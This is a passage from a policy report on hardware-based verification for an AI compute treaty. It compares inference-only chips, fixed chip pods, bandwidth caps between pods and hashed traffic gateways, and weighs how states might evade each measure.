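These limits do not rule out training. Scher and Thiergart cite a blog post that shows how to train a model on Inferentia, and they think a treaty would need new chips designed to be bad at training. They warn that this may prove "extremely difficult or effectively impossible" against a determined state, because the owner could send the missing operations to other chips or approximate them. They are even less hopeful about using software to block the backward calculation on ordinary chips, because that calculation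 is so similar to other arithmetic.

Satellites could not identify an inference-only chip. Inspectors would have to compare the finished chip with its approved design, probably at the factory, and then make sure the owner installed the same chips. However, an owner cannot easily rebuild a chip's circuits, so the inference-only design would be more permanent than the missing switch on a converted B-52H.

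The owner could also get around the limit through reinforcement learning, using inference-only chips to generate the model's attempts at tasks and a smaller number of ordinary chips to update its weights. A treaty would therefore have to limit the ordinary chips as well, and perhaps how often the owner could load an updated model onto the inference-only chips.

### The A800's slower connections

The other proposals depend on the connections between chips. Developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange gradients, but a few dozen to a few hundred well-connected chips can run one efficiently. Slower connections should therefore hinder training more than inference.

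The United States tried a mild version of this in October 2022, when it restricted exports to China of chips that combined high computing performance with fast interconnect. Nvidia's A100 could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s). Nvidia introduced the A800 for Chinese customers, with the same computing performance but an interconnect speed of 400 GB/s.

The US Commerce Department judged that the slightly slower chips that companies like Nvidia sold to China had "nearly comparable AI model training capability", according to CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*. Lower bandwidth slows a training run only while chips are exchanging data. If they spend 10 percent of the run doing so, a third less bandwidth makes the exchange take one and a half times as long, but the whole run takes only 5 percent longer. The United States extended its controls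 to a much larger set of chips in October 2023.

Another country also could not have used the A800 as a visible sign of compliance, because its distinguishing feature was the speed of a connection inside a server, which no satellite can photograph. An inspector could read the model number, but would have to test the connection if they suspected a false label. The owner could also make up for the lower speed without altering the chips, by buying more of them or by arranging the work so that they exchanged less data.

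### Fixed sets of chips

A stricter design would give chips fast connections only within a small, fixed group, and slow connections to everything outside it. Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the research organisation RAND proposed a version called "Fixed Set" in 2024, in which each group, or pod, is preauthorised (Ansari 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, from rebuilding.tech, suggests selling chips in fixed sets as one way to make them less useful to buyers who break export rules.

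The restriction could be part of the chip itself. Scher and Thiergart also describe a secure processor beside each chip that would encrypt the chip's outgoing data so that only chips in the same pod could read it.

If the limit held, it would greatly reduce what the owner could train. Meta used 16,384 H100s to train Llama 3.1 405B. A pod of 128 chips would need about 19 years to do what Meta's cluster did in 54 days. The owner could still train smaller models in each pod.

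An inspector could test the restriction by trying to connect chips from different pods, but could not see it from outside the building. An owner could remove it only by defeating the chip's security or extracting its secret keys. Whoever controlled the authorisations could also undo it legally by approving a larger pod, so the two governments would have to agree on who controlled them.

The limit on traffic between pods also has to be very low. Ansari reports that one proposal, which grew out of a US government request for comment, would cap it at 1 GB/s. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) doubts that such limits will work for long, because researchers at DeepMind have shown that large-scale training can use about a hundredth of the usual communication between chips. According to Ansari, startups have already trained models with up to 10 billion weights on computers in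 different continents linked by ordinary internet connections.

### Slower links between pods

An owner could also create pods from existing chips by changing the network equipment around them. Regulating clusters in this way has a partial precedent. In October 2023, President Biden ordered cloud companies to report clusters that exceeded 10²⁰ operations per second and had networking faster than 100 gigabits per second (Gb/s). President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

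Scher and Thiergart propose a much lower limit. Chips in a pod of 128 would communicate at 400 Gb/s or more, but data could enter or leave the pod at only 1 megabit per second (Mb/s) in each direction. They derive the 1 Mb/s limit from Llama 3.1 405B.

1. In ordinary training, each pod holds a copy of the model and learns from different data, and the pods combine their gradients after every step. The model has 405 billion weights, so at two bytes per gradient each pod must send and receive about 810 gigabytes. A step takes 6.2 seconds, so the pod needs about 131 GB/s in each direction.
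2. For inference, the same pod reads up to about 40,000 tokens per second. At 17 bits per token, that is 85 kilobytes per second (kB/s), about 1.5 million times less.
3. A government evading the limit would use more economical training methods. One team trained a model with 1.1 billion weights almost as well as usual while combining updates only once every 125 steps, and another compressed gradients 117-fold when adapting an existing model. If a large model could combine updates 100 times less often and compress them 100-fold, each pod would need only 13.1 megabytes per second (MB/s).
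4. The proposed limit of 1 Mb/s equals 125 kB/s. That is about one and a half times what inference needs, and about a hundredth of what the economical training methods need.

At this limit, a training run spread over many pods would take roughly 100 times as long. The owner might instead divide a model's layers among the pods, which would pass intermediate results from one to the next. Scher and Thiergart calculate that even with hundredfold compression, 128 pods could train this way on only about 1,250 tokens per second, compared with 2.6 million in Meta's training run.

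These figures help to settle the disagreement about distributed training. The low-bandwidth methods in the third step would fit under a cap of 1 GB/s, which is about 76 times what they need, but not under a cap of 1 Mb/s. Better methods could eventually work under the lower cap too, but Scher and Thiergart's calculation already includes the hundredfold reduction that *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* mentions. Their estimate is still rough because it multiplies reductions from separate experiments on much smaller models.

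Loading Llama onto a pod at the 1 Mb/s limit would take about 75 days, so Scher and Thiergart would let each pod use its fast connection briefly, perhaps once every 48 hours. At 400 Gb/s, the model would load in about 16 seconds. A cheater could also use the fast connection to combine training updates across pods, but at Meta's pace each pod would run about 28,000 steps between uses, far more than the 125 to 500 in the experiments.

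Reinforcement learning would be harder to stop. Pods could spend two days generating attempts at training tasks, which would look like permitted inference, and send the text out through the slow connection. Other chips could use it to update the model, and the pods could load the new version at the next opening. The two-day delay would make training less efficient, but the bandwidth limit alone would not prevent it.

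Inspectors could check the arrangement without seeing any code, but what they would check is invisible to satellites. Scher and Thiergart suggest a switch whose position is easy to see, with cameras and random inspections to confirm that nobody has added a cable. Inspectors would also need to check that the approved cables were not faster than they seemed. A hidden radio as fast as a 5G phone would have about 500 times the allowed speed, so each pod might need a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals.

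The arrangement would be even easier to reverse than the B-52H conversions, because technicians could simply reconnect the pods. Scher and Thiergart see this partly as an advantage, since governments may accept a limit more readily if they can leave it. Training a new model after reconnecting the pods would still take time. If a large training run took two months, working cameras would give the other side most of that time to respond.

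### One-way connections

Scher and Thiergart briefly consider restricting the direction in which data flows instead of its speed. The owner would declare that one group of chips held a model's early layers and another held the later ones. Network equipment would let data pass only from the first group to the second. Inference could continue, but gradients could not return to the early layers, so the two groups could not train the whole model together.

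A strict version would not suit a chatbot, because a language model must feed each token it produces back into its first layer before calculating the next. The equipment would need a narrow return path for tokens, and the treaty would again have to limit how much data that path could carry. Each group might also train a smaller model of its own.

Inspectors could examine the equipment and trace the cables, but satellites could not. The owner could undo the restriction by adding a return cable. Scher and Thiergart think the restriction would probably require custom equipment, and say it is unclear how easily an owner could cheat.

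### How soon the hardware could be ready

Estimates for these features differ widely.

| Feature | Scher and Thiergart's rating | Their time estimate | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference-only chips | Medium | 1 to 4 years | None |
| Software that blocks training operations | Low | 2 to 15 years | None |
| Fixed sets built into chips | Medium | 3 to 5 years | Speculative |
| Network equipment that limits traffic between pods | High | 1 to 2 years | Near-term |

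Scher and Thiergart give a "high" rating when they know of no major technical obstacle, and "medium" when fewer than 200 experts could probably make the necessary advance in a year. They assume governments would act as urgently as the United States did after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They call their assumptions very optimistic and have low confidence in most of the ratings. Ansari instead rates how developed each technology already is, which helps to explain why the ratings for fixed sets differ. All three consider network equipment the most practical option.

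Wasil and colleagues mention a networking limit as a possible treaty rule. They separate methods that a country can use alone from those that need access to sites or special hardware. Every feature in the table belongs to the second group, so a treaty that relied only on satellites could not use any of them.

### Checking what the chips did

Because hardware limits are difficult to build, much of the research has turned to checking how owners use ordinary chips. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification:

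- security features inside AI chips that record what they do
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure power use and other physical signs
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence agencies

None of these layers requires a chip to be incapable of training. The owner declares what its chips have run, and the other side checks that the declaration is true and that it accounts for the chips' time. These checks could support more detailed rules than a hardware limit could, such as a requirement to test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it widely.

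Baker and colleagues reviewed the literature, interviewed 18 experts, and found a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified. But they expect states could get around the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. The other three layers could start sooner, though whistleblowing depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

Scher and Thiergart suggest another method that resembles a START exhibition. While an owner ran an approved model, inspectors would read the code and record the chips' power use and network traffic. Later they would compare new measurements with that record, and would see the code again only if the pattern changed. Scher and Thiergart think this could be ready within two years, but the owner would have to show inspectors its code whenever it introduced a new kind of work.

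Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, apply a similar idea to everything that enters or leaves a cluster. Their system uses hashes, short codes calculated from data. Even a small change in the data produces a different hash, and nobody can work backward from a hash to the data.

1. All traffic between the cluster and the outside world passes through a gateway. Separate physical monitoring has to confirm that there is no other connection.
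2. The gateway overwrites parts of each message's technical label that could hide a signal, using random numbers to which both sides contribute. It also releases messages on a fixed schedule, so that the owner cannot send a signal through their timing.
3. The gateway calculates hashes of the contents and sends them to the other side, while the owner keeps the full data.
4. Later, the other side chooses some of the hashes. The owner must supply the matching data to a secure facility, which repeats the declared work and confirms that it produces the same hashes.

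Random checks can work even if they cover very little of the traffic. If one record in a thousand were false, 3,200 checks would have a 96 percent chance of catching at least one false record. For a cluster of 100,000 chips, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the owner would need to store at most 1,260 petabytes a year. The hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of such a data centre.

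These are calculations, and Cankaya and colleagues have not yet built the device. Their only test result comes from a software simulation that handled about 39 Mb/s, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 Gb/s. Speed may not be the main obstacle, since other researchers have built equipment that cleans traffic at 100 Gb/s.

More seriously, the owner could hide information in a model's answers. Repeating a calculation can produce slightly different results, so the checks must tolerate small deviations. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this leaves room for about 0.1 bits of hidden data per token. A cluster of 200,000 chips working at full capacity could then leak about 40 Mb/s, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Making the calculations exactly repeatable would remove most of this leak, and some developers have already done so for their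 own models.

The gateway is meant to make the results of secret work hard to take out of the cluster, but it would not directly stop the work itself. Cankaya and colleagues suggest adding taps between the chips, which would bring the system closer to Baker and colleagues' second layer.

### Cost, old chips, secrets and trust

Owners would object to any feature that made permitted work slower. Scher and Thiergart think their limit would have little effect on work with text, but it could prevent a pod from producing images or video. They suggest limiting most pods to text and watching the others more closely.

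Even text could become a problem as inference gets faster. Cankaya and colleagues assume that one chip can produce 2,000 tokens per second. At that rate, a pod of 128 chips would need about 4.4 Mb/s, over four times the proposed limit. If the pod sent each token in the usual chatbot format, which takes about 200 bytes, it would need about 51 MB/s, almost four times what the economical training methods would use. The two papers assume different models, so the comparison is only approximate, but owners would clearly have to remove this formatting before data left a pod. Negotiators would also have to raise the limit over time, which would leave more room for training.

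New chip designs would not change the millions of chips already in use. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop chips that measure their own use, and another four years for them to become widespread. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) accepts that much of the world's computing power would stay outside such a system during the transition, but argues that this share would fall as owners bought new chips. Replacement may be too slow for an urgent agreement, and a government planning to cheat would have a reason to keep its old chips.

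Network limits and gateways avoid this delay because they work with existing chips, but inspectors must know where those chips are. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require countries to move nearly all their AI chips into declared, monitored facilities. According to the accompanying commentary, this should be fairly easy to confirm for large data centres, while each government would be largely responsible for bringing in chips from smaller ones.

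Companies would also worry about their trade secrets. Limits on cables reveal the least, because inspectors do not need to see a company's code, data or model. Hashes can reveal a message if each one covers a single token, because the other side could hash all of the about 200,000 tokens in a model's vocabulary and find the match. Cankaya and colleagues would prevent this by hashing many messages together. Repeating the work is riskier, because the owner has to bring its model to a facility that both sides trust. Scher and Thiergart estimate that creating such a facility would take one to six years.

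The hardest objection to features inside a chip is that states may not trust the manufacturer. China might suspect that an American chip contained a hidden way to spy on its owner or shut the chip down, and the United States would have similar doubts about a Chinese one. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey of methods for checking chip designs and factories. The survey concluded that no single method gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. Some proposals would also let an authority disable chips remotely, and Ansari expects many states to reject that power if one country holds it.

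Cankaya and colleagues try to avoid the problem by having each side supply the parts of the gateway it relies on. Simple optical splitters copy the light in a fibre, so each side can check what the other's equipment sends without being able to change it. A suspicious government could examine a splitter or a cable much more easily than an H100, which has 80 billion transistors.
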